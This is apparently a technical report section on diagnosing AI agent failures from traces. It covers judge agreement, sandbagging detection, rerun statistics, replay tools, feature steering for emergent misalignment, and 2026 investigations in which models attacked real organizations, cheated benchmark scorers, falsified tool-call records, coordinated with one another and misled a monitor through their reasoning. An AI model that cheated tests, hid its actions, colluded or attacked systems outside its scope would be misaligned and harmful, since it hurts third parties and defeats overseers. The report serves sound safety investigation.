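Insights Generator uses a language model to extract features, then relies on statistics. When the researchers removed the extraction tool, an automated agent working from the reports solved 19 of 144 APEX-Agents tasks instead of 34. None of the other removals had an effect larger than chance variation. The language model seems most useful for turning the meaning of a trace into a column of data that ordinary statistical methods can analyze.

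### Failures and hidden misalignment

The tests of Insights Generator used agents' task failures that a grader had already marked. They do not show that the system can find misalignment that an agent conceals or cheating that the grader missed. The system can also work without success labels, but then it has to find patterns with no indication of which ones are bad.

An experiment by Anthropic provides some evidence on concealed misbehavior. An automated auditing agent examined a set of models that included three saboteurs and exposed only one of them on its own. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behavior. The scores were therefore useful for deciding what to read, even where the automated audit reached no correct conclusion.

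Sandbagging is harder still to detect. METR looked for natural examples in its existing runs and found none of the severe kinds, so the detection rates above come mostly from models instructed to sandbag. In many of those runs, the model stated its plan openly in its reasoning, and the judge performed worse when that reasoning was hidden. Real sandbagging might look exactly like the work of a weaker model. METR suggests that detecting it may require comparing an agent's performance across tasks, which no judge can do from a single trace.

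### Checking the analysis

Language models can make errors when they analyze traces, and fluent writing tends to make those errors harder to notice. All 951 traces that Insights Generator cited in its reports on SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam existed, but only 62% of the quotations for SpreadsheetBench and 41% for Humanity's Last Exam matched the traces word for word. Another language model checked findings on these two benchmarks from all the systems in the comparison against the cited traces, and rated about 18% of the findings as less than fully supported.

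One simple way to check a model's verdicts is to use a second judge. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a Claude judge and a GPT judge independently decided whether agents had taken planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. They agreed on 87% to 98% of runs, depending on which model the agent used. A reviewer can start with the runs where the judges disagree. Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right, because both judges can make the same mistake, such as accepting an agent's justification for cheating.

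Errors can also arise between the verdicts and the conclusion. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may parse data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions or pick convenient examples, and that these choices are easy to miss in hundreds of lines of logs. Its remedy, part of Docent, is to have the agent write its analysis as a plan with two kinds of steps. Query steps filter, group or join the data, and show the query alongside the resulting table. Reading steps have a language model answer a question about each item and cite the passages it used. By default, a person must approve each reading step before it runs.

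In a demonstration, Transluce looked for cheating on the software benchmark SWE-rebench. A query step selected 200 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful, and a reading step had GPT-5.5 score each one for suspicious behavior from 1 to 10. This took about 15 minutes and revealed several cases of cheating. Successful runs are the right ones to start from, because a run with undetected cheating is marked as a success. The plan shows the selection step, so a reviewer could notice a poor choice before paying for the analysis.

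The verdicts can be wrong even when the plan is visible, so someone still has to read a sample of the traces. The sample should include some that the judge did not flag, because flagged traces alone can't show how many cases the judge missed. The UK AI Security Institute offers a similar open-source tool, Inspect Scout, and its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a step-by-step procedure for using it.

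## Testing whether grouped runs have one cause

A cluster or correlation only suggests a cause. In the invented example, the judge with 90% recall flags 6.3% of the runs on the new image and 1.0% of the others. The flawed grader would explain this difference, but so would harder tasks on that image or an unreliable tool that makes honest work difficult.

An investigator can test whether grouped runs share a cause by changing the suspected cause, keeping everything else the same, and rerunning the tasks many times. If the grader is the shared cause, repairing it should reduce all four strategies. If only test edits decline, the change has blocked one strategy and left the cause in place. The original and changed versions should run during the same period, because a provider can update the model without notice.

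### How many reruns a test needs

Suppose the investigator copies the new image, repairs only the grader, and runs the same mix of tasks on both versions. The judge should flag about 6% of runs on the flawed version. If the hypothesis is right, it should flag only about 1% on the repaired version, all of them false alarms. The number of runs needed on each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

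where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two rates. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 6% and 1%, the result is 7.84 × 0.0663 / 0.0025, or about 208. The formula is slightly optimistic for rare events, so 250 runs per version is a safer number. Ten would be nearly useless, since even the flawed version has a 54% chance of producing ten runs without any cheating.

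With 250 runs, the investigator can expect about 15 cases of cheating on the flawed version, including only one or two with helper scripts. That is too few to show that every strategy has declined. But the 2,000 original runs already show how common each strategy was. For each strategy, the last column of the table gives the number of reruns needed on the repaired version. If the strategy still occurred at its old rate, the chance of finding no case in that many reruns would be less than 5%.

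| Strategy | Rate on the flawed image | Reruns without a case needed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit tests | 2.4% | 124 |
| Hard-code answers | 1.8% | 165 |
| Overwrite a results file | 1.2% | 249 |
| Use a helper script | 0.6% | 498 |

About 500 reruns without cheating would therefore cover all four. The judge would wrongly flag about five of them, few enough for a person to read in full. The investigator can also record details that the original runs did not, such as which files the helper scripts open. This makes the fourth strategy visible.

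The reruns should cover many tasks, because repeating one task 500 times would show little about the others. If each task runs once on each version, McNemar's test can compare the pairs, ignoring tasks with the same result on both versions. Suppose agents cheat on 13 tasks only on the flawed version and on 2 only on the repaired one. If agents were equally likely to cheat on both versions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time.

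### Repairs and lucky reruns

OpenHands ran a patch-and-rerun test when it removed the project history from Commit0. When the patch makes a grader stricter, the investigator should count attempts to cheat separately from successes, because the patch can stop cheating from succeeding without stopping agents from trying. If attempts continue at the old rate, the grader's flaw let cheating succeed, but something else, possibly a disposition, led agents to try it.

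A failure can also disappear by chance. In the invented example, if every task has the same 6% risk of cheating, a run that cheated has a 94% chance of not cheating when someone repeats it. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) shows why a repair needs to be compared with plain repetition. On one benchmark, a language model resubmitted the same faulty program in 8% of cases when it received a record of how the program had executed, compared with 28% without the record. But where the failing test was hidden, these repair attempts were no more productive than writing new programs from scratch.

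### Replaying a run from a saved step

Restarting a task can change every decision that led to the failure. A replay instead keeps the run up to a chosen step and lets the agent continue from there.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a replay tool called SymTrace and tested it on 536 failed runs, collected by giving 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems. SymTrace records every request to the model or a tool and its reply. To replay a run, it restarts the system and returns the recorded replies, after checking that each request matches the original. At the chosen step, the model and tools start answering live again, so any difference after that point can't come from differences in the earlier steps.

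Rerunning the whole task reproduced the original failure in 68% of attempts, and replaying it up to the point of failure did so in 81%. The advantage of replaying grew from about 10 percentage points when the replay preserved two or three steps to 26 points when it preserved nine or more. Replays are not exact copies, partly because the outside world changes. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests.

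Successful runs were unstable too. The researchers repeated 54 of them three times each, and 39 failed at least once, even though the model's randomness setting was zero.

Up to three complete reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures. A single replay repaired 20.1% when it started from a step with visible symptoms, such as repeated actions without progress, and included an instruction aimed at the symptom. Replays from a random step repaired 3.7%. Luan and colleagues point out that the choice of step and the instruction were tested only together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

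A passing grade doesn't prove that the fault was repaired either. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. Neither the original run nor the reruns found the necessary weather records, but one rerun based an answer of 30% on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted it.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to test explanations that a language model proposes after reading a log. It splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan and asks the model what went wrong in each part. It then edits the suspected instruction or plan and replays the run from that point three times. The table shows how often each verdict occurred on three sets of tasks.

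| Verdict on the explanation | Condition | AssistantBench (72 parts) | GAIA, all levels (99 parts) | GAIA, easiest level (63 parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two replays succeed | 15% | 16% | 35% |
| Partially validated | Fewer succeed, but at least two carry out the edit and make clear progress | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Refuted | At least two carry out the edit, without clear progress | 14% | 21% | 24% |
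| Inconclusive | Anything else | 67% | 58% | 29% |

Overall, replays turned a failure into a success 18% to 28% of the time on these sets and 49% of the time on a set of mathematics problems.

In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to an agent being unable to find a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. In an inconclusive case, DoVer instructed an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for scrolling that far. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

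With only three replays, a useless edit would have a 10% chance of counting as validated if unedited replays succeeded 20% of the time. Replaying the same step without the edit would show how often it succeeds anyway. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits can each repair the same run, so a successful edit doesn't identify the only possible cause.

Both tools diagnose failures one run at a time. To test for a shared cause, an investigator could make the same change in runs that used different strategies. Replaying each run from just before it cheated can take far fewer attempts than starting over, because the run is likely to cheat again. If half of the unedited replays cheat and 5% of the edited ones do, about 20 of each will usually be enough to detect the difference. But if the saved beginning already contains a decision to cheat, the replay can't show what led to it.

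### Editing the evidence that a model has seen

If the suspected cause is a disposition of the model, an investigator can't test it by repairing a file and has to change either what the model reads before it acts or the model itself. Anthropic did both after searches of its stored transcripts revealed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated target. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

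In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. This diagnosis relied on the models' written reasoning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) tested the diagnosis by resampling. The researchers cut each trace at a chosen step, edited the evidence, and had the model continue from there many times. When the model needed several steps, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs. If a false belief had caused the attacks, evidence that the targets were real should have stopped them.

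| Model | Edit | Continued without the edit | Continued with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A statement that the host was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its reasoning that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
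| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A firm note in the user's turn forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The measures differ between models, so the rates are comparable only within one model.

Mythos 5 had published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software packages. At the step where it was about to commit to this plan, signs of a real network raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88% of continuations, but did not change its actions. Only the unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated route instead.

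The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It was more likely to give up when the instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty. With that option, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline.

Opus 4.7 had recognized all along that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real therefore didn't change its behavior, but evidence that access was forbidden did. After the notice on the target system, most of the remaining activity was limited to reading data.

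Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Another experiment supports the claim of biased reasoning. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

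The experiments give weaker support for the idea that one disposition caused all three incidents, since different kinds of evidence stopped different models. However, all three models were more likely to stop if a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing they read. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time in that case, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The open internet connection is a much clearer shared cause, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened without it.

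Anthropic also kept the trace the same and changed the model that continued it. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of continuations, and the newer Opus 5 held back in all of them. But from a similar point in the internal research model's trace, Opus 5 almost never held back, so testing it on only one trace would have given a misleading picture of its disposition. These comparisons covered only the next turn, and Opus 5 was continuing actions that another model had chosen.

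The UK's AI Security Institute ran similar experiments on a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that replaces a long trace when the model runs out of room for it. Even with 16 edits indicating that the target was an uninvolved person, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples.

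All of this evidence comes from simulations, and a model that recognizes a simulation may correctly conclude that its actions are harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to be reliable. Resampling also starts from a trace in which the model may already have misbehaved, so some of the later misbehavior may continue the earlier pattern.

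### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic then searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut technically obeyed the rules, fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it. If training had rewarded the habit directly, the rate would probably have risen. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated, which was true in training. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended because the environment was flawed.

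A training experiment gave a clearer result. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that was built from the same partly trained model but received more training on respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the partly trained model averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with extra training about 2.8. The extra training therefore seems to reduce biased reasoning, but the experiment does not show where that reasoning came from.

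Anthropic had removed early versions of such training tasks before it released Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers removing them a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. The original comparison was hard to interpret because the version without these tasks also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions.

### Causes inside the model

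In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is the clearest known case of one disposition producing many kinds of misbehavior. These answers may have nothing in common that is visible in the logs, so some researchers have looked for the cause in the network's internal activity.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that incorrect training data from many narrow domains activated "misaligned persona" features. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognizable concept or style. The "toxic persona" feature had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. This is the same kind of test as repairing a grader, in which researchers change one thing and check whether many different behaviors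 change together. Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject.

Later work found similar features in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them close to their original behavior. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a training collection for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something the model had already learned.

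A feature found in a misaligned model might be a result of the fine-tuning rather than a cause of the behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* therefore identified its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. It also compared the effects of blocking and adding these directions with those of blocking and adding the same number of random directions. Without this control, a drop in misalignment might only mean that removing any part of the network's activity disrupts its behavior.

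The explanation is not settled. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different personas distinct and stable. It proposes, but leaves to future work, fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving that ability. If the model still became misaligned, that would mean a shift toward a harmful persona can occur without this damage.

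Reward hacking during training can also lead to other misbehavior. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight production models never did. This is strong evidence that such training can make a model more willing to cross boundaries in general. It does not show that reward hacking caused any of the real incidents, because Anthropic deliberately trained the variant to reward hack. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to escape their sandboxes more often than others, but has not confirmed this.

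Experiments on a model's training or internal activity can reveal a cause that is present in every run, which comparing logs can't do because there are no runs without the cause to compare against. Steering a feature also doesn't rely on the model's account of its own reasons. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. And a feature that can produce misbehavior in an experiment may not have contributed to a particular incident.

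Anthropic examined the model's internal activity from the Mythos 5 incident, using a tool that describes the activity in ordinary sentences. The model's reasoning called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can invent details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The company still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. However, it had to revise its July diagnosis, which was based on written reasoning.

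## Two transcript investigations in 2026

Anthropic had to find its models' attacks on real systems among its stored runs before it could test what caused them. OpenAI already knew that agents had broken into Hugging Face, but not how so many separate runs had become involved. METR, working with the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to explain this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

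### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have had no connection. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which this could have happened. They halted all cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and identified three incidents on the second. The incidents involved six runs, and in four of them Claude attacked the same company. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

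Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A person reading runs at random would have to read about 55,000 of them, or 39%, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The search was quick because it looked for one specific condition.

Anthropic's investigation also missed a set of runs with internet access. To save time, the company had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. Staff came across the missed runs in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, and found a fourth incident among them. It dated from January, making it the oldest of the four, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The error occurred in selecting the runs, before anyone had judged their contents.

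Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first stage, which works like a template search, reduced the material by a factor of about 50 but could find only misbehavior that involved the internet. If an agent had sabotaged files inside a sealed environment, its trace might have contained no web address, in which case Claude would never have reviewed it.

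Finding the four known incidents again is a limited test of recall. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find four particular ones about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it set up the scan. The result is good evidence that similar incidents are rare in the collection, but the scan could have missed a few.

### One misconfiguration and two dispositions

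All four incidents happened in exercises that had an open internet connection and were built by the same outside partner, a company called Irregular. These shared features were easy to see once Anthropic had found the incidents.

In three of the four incidents, the model also could not finish the exercise as intended. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target without success. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a second configuration error made the abort command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits.

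The connection let the models reach real systems, but Anthropic attributes their continued attacks on those systems to the two dispositions described earlier, biased reasoning and recklessness. These dispositions took a different form in each model.

| Model | How it interpreted its situation | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Described what it saw as simulated for 72% of its actions and ignored the question for 27% | The session timed out |
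| Internal research model | Tested at length whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a replica | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise | It lost access to the system |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, without ever calling them simulated | It used up its budget |

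Searching the models' reasoning for claims that the internet was simulated would have found the first two incidents and probably missed the others. A rubric such as "the agent attacked a system without checking that it was allowed to" would have been more likely to cover all four.

The evidence for the dispositions comes from only seven runs by four models that Anthropic trained months apart, and Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the January incident. Language models did the grading behind the percentages in the table, and Anthropic could not check all of their verdicts. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

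### A monitor that accepted the model's explanation

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One monitor reads transcripts after the fact. Its first stage uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for suspicious actions, and a second stage filters what the first flags. The monitor is mainly meant to catch sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless behavior.

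| Incident | Monitor sees the reasoning | Monitor sees only instructions, tool calls and results |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged |
| Opus 4.7 | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack | No figure published |
| Internal research model | Caught | Nothing flagged |

The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor relied on this claim and classified the attack as permitted. Without this reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions.

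Removing the reasoning does not work in every case, however. The internal research model's actions alone did not make it clear that anyone had been harmed, and the monitor caught that incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. An organization could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any run that either version flags, which would have caught all three incidents in this test.

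It would also produce more false alarms, and Anthropic has not published how often either version flags honest runs of similar exercises. That rate matters because even an honest run has to attack a target. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which normally stop customers from using Claude for attacks, would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. They would presumably block an honest run for the same reason, and Anthropic leaves them off in these evaluations because they flag so much.

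Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more specific safeguard introduced after the incidents, a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff can check whether a sealed environment has internet access, so the model's assessment of this should matter less.

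### What connected the Hugging Face runs

On July 8, OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve secret data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR, about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of these agents used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

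The agents in these runs did very different things. Some investigated how the scorer worked, some tried to swap their target program for an easier one, some tried to falsify the record of their own actions, and many attacked Hugging Face. METR connects these behaviors through broken tasks, a mistaken belief and the message board.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had these impossible tasks. While looking, they noticed that other agents were using the same package server.

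Within hours, the agents had worked out the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Because of this mistaken belief, hundreds of agents with different tasks shared the goal of making a cheat look legitimate. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scoring worked.

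The agents used the message board to work together on this common goal. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this agent. On July 11, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. The 700 attacking runs therefore provide far fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence.

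METR used a language model to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping other agents (an agent could have several motives). It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

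Which of the three conditions counts as the cause depends on which behavior is being explained. Repairing the broken tasks would probably have prevented much of the cheating. Isolating the agents properly would probably have prevented the joint attack, though individual agents with impossible tasks might still have cheated. Correcting the belief about the scorer might have ended the search for a better cheat early, but only because the agents would then have cheated successfully.

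A disposition to help each other may also have contributed to the agents' behavior. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In a sweep of all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings during training, which might explain their willingness to help each other. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, so that question remains open.

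### How the analysts read the traces

Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The main analysis had four parts:

1. OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts by searching for the address of the message board. Together with an earlier, overlapping set, this made about 1,300.
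2. The analysts sorted the board's 1.2 million entries with fixed text patterns, using the agents' own conventions for marking questions, results and files. This put about 93% of the entries in a category. Most entries were fragments of files.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, looking for twelve kinds of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report.
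4. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked out the most important messages that each agent had written or read. Matching the two showed which runs had influenced which. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then used the surrounding context to sort the messages into 56 kinds of work.

The fourth part was essential for understanding how the runs were related, since most messages were too cryptic to interpret alone. It is a version of linking runs by dependency, with messages as the links.

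The analysts also had to reconstruct when each action took place to put events in order, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They used moments when an agent happened to see the current time and estimated the rest from these. In about 139,000 tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. However, the known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy over long stretches without one. The worst error was about nine hours, which could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

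The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, not counting labor.

### Errors, missing data and false records

The sweeps have no measured precision or recall because nobody had labeled a set of these transcripts to test them on. Follow-up checks give a rough idea of how reliable the sweeps are.

| What the classifier looked for | Result | What is known about its errors |
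|---|---|---|
| Agents that considered alerting a person | 10 hits | Only 3 to 6 were real |
| Runs with falsified tool calls | 96 runs | It missed several known cases |
| Agents interested in tampering with their transcripts | At least 20% of agents | Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50% |
| Automatic messages sent when the scorer ran | 351 messages | METR expects that most were false positives |
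| Kind of work a message belonged to | 56 kinds | It often confused tampering with transcripts and tricking the scorer, so METR merged the two |

The agents that analyzed the results made mistakes too. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Anthropic's monitor showed a similar weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's explanation.

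GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident it was helping to analyze. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis but could not rule out that it had. Greenblatt adds that the incident was still not easy to understand, even though the analyzing agents were about as capable as the agents they studied.

About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one tool call whose record did not match what had actually run. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people. METR found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries in its transcript, but a successful change might leave no sign.

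Most methods for comparing runs treat tool calls as the most reliable part of a trace, so even small-scale falsification is a serious problem for them. If there were a separate recording that the agent could not access, investigators could check the transcript against it. In this incident, the agents' written reasoning helped because they commented on their tests as they ran them.

To estimate how much data was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched its transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of another six. METR concludes that it has transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts record only a little over 90% of that activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, often because the agent's isolated environment had been reset. A small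 share of the agents' communication took place outside the board.

The investigation covered events up to July 13, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. OpenAI could also redact the report. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### What the fuller dataset changed

The investigators' understanding changed considerably between visits.

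| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | How agents reasoned about ethics, what kinds of messages they sent, and how their conventions developed |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | That agents had falsified tool calls, that one agent had coordinated much of the work, and how the various projects fitted together |

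OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later traced about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and could attribute only about a quarter of them to agents in that set. It estimated that the set accounted for roughly 30% of the activity, which meant the investigators had been missing most of the runs involved.

Selecting transcripts by signs of intrusion also favors runs that took part in the break-in over those that led up to it. An agent that spent days studying the scorer but never touched Hugging Face would be easy to miss, even though its messages might show why the others attacked. The later search for the board's address included any agent that had used the board.

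Besides having more data, the analysts could process more text per minute by the third visit, because OpenAI had raised their limit to ten times its original level. They also asked better questions. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsified tool calls, so after coming across some examples, the analysts added a sweep specifically for tampering. Greenblatt recalls that they reached a decent understanding of many key points only on the final day.

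### Comparing the two investigations

Both investigations relied heavily on a plain text search for a shared resource. Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, and OpenAI searched for the address of the message board. Language models then read the results. The worst omissions also came from how the transcripts were selected. Anthropic's first search left out the runs that contained the January incident, and OpenAI's first selection left out most of the attack.

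The investigators knew what to search for only because of earlier discoveries. Anthropic got the idea of checking for internet access from OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI already knew about the message board when METR arrived.

The next table estimates what each method described earlier would have shown. Except for the text searches, the reading by language models and Anthropic's experiments, the entries are inferred from how the methods work, and neither investigation tested them.

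| Method | Anthropic's incidents | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| System-level recording | Connections to public servers from an environment labeled as offline, probably the earliest and clearest sign | Unusual use of the package server, but not what the messages meant |
| Templates | Runs that mention public addresses, nearly all of them harmless | Nearly every agent on the board, once someone knew its address |
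| Clustering | Probably nothing, since seven runs are too few and attacks are normal in these exercises | A large new group of message-writing actions, with the agents' projects in separate clusters |
| Drift detection | Nothing in weekly averages | A sharp rise in traffic on the package server within hours |
| Comparing attributes | The same partner in every incident | The package server, and possibly the broken tasks |
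| Language models reading single runs | Most of the attacks, though a model's reasoning could mislead the reader | Many individual cheats, but not how the agents coordinated |
| Experiments | Evidence for the two dispositions | Not possible for the main model |

Comparing attributes would have been especially informative for Anthropic. If Irregular's exercises had made up a hypothetical 10% of the runs, the chance that four unrelated incidents would all fall among them would be 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in 10,000. The calculation uses incidents instead of runs because the four Opus 4.7 runs repeated one exercise and may not be independent.

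The same comparison is harder for the Hugging Face attack, because METR's main dataset contains only agents that had used the message board. An analyst would also need the tasks of the thousands of agents that never used it to find out whether broken tasks made agents more likely to join the board. For example, a finding that 80% of agents on the board had impossible tasks would be hard to interpret without knowing the share among all agents. If that share were 35%, the link would be strong.

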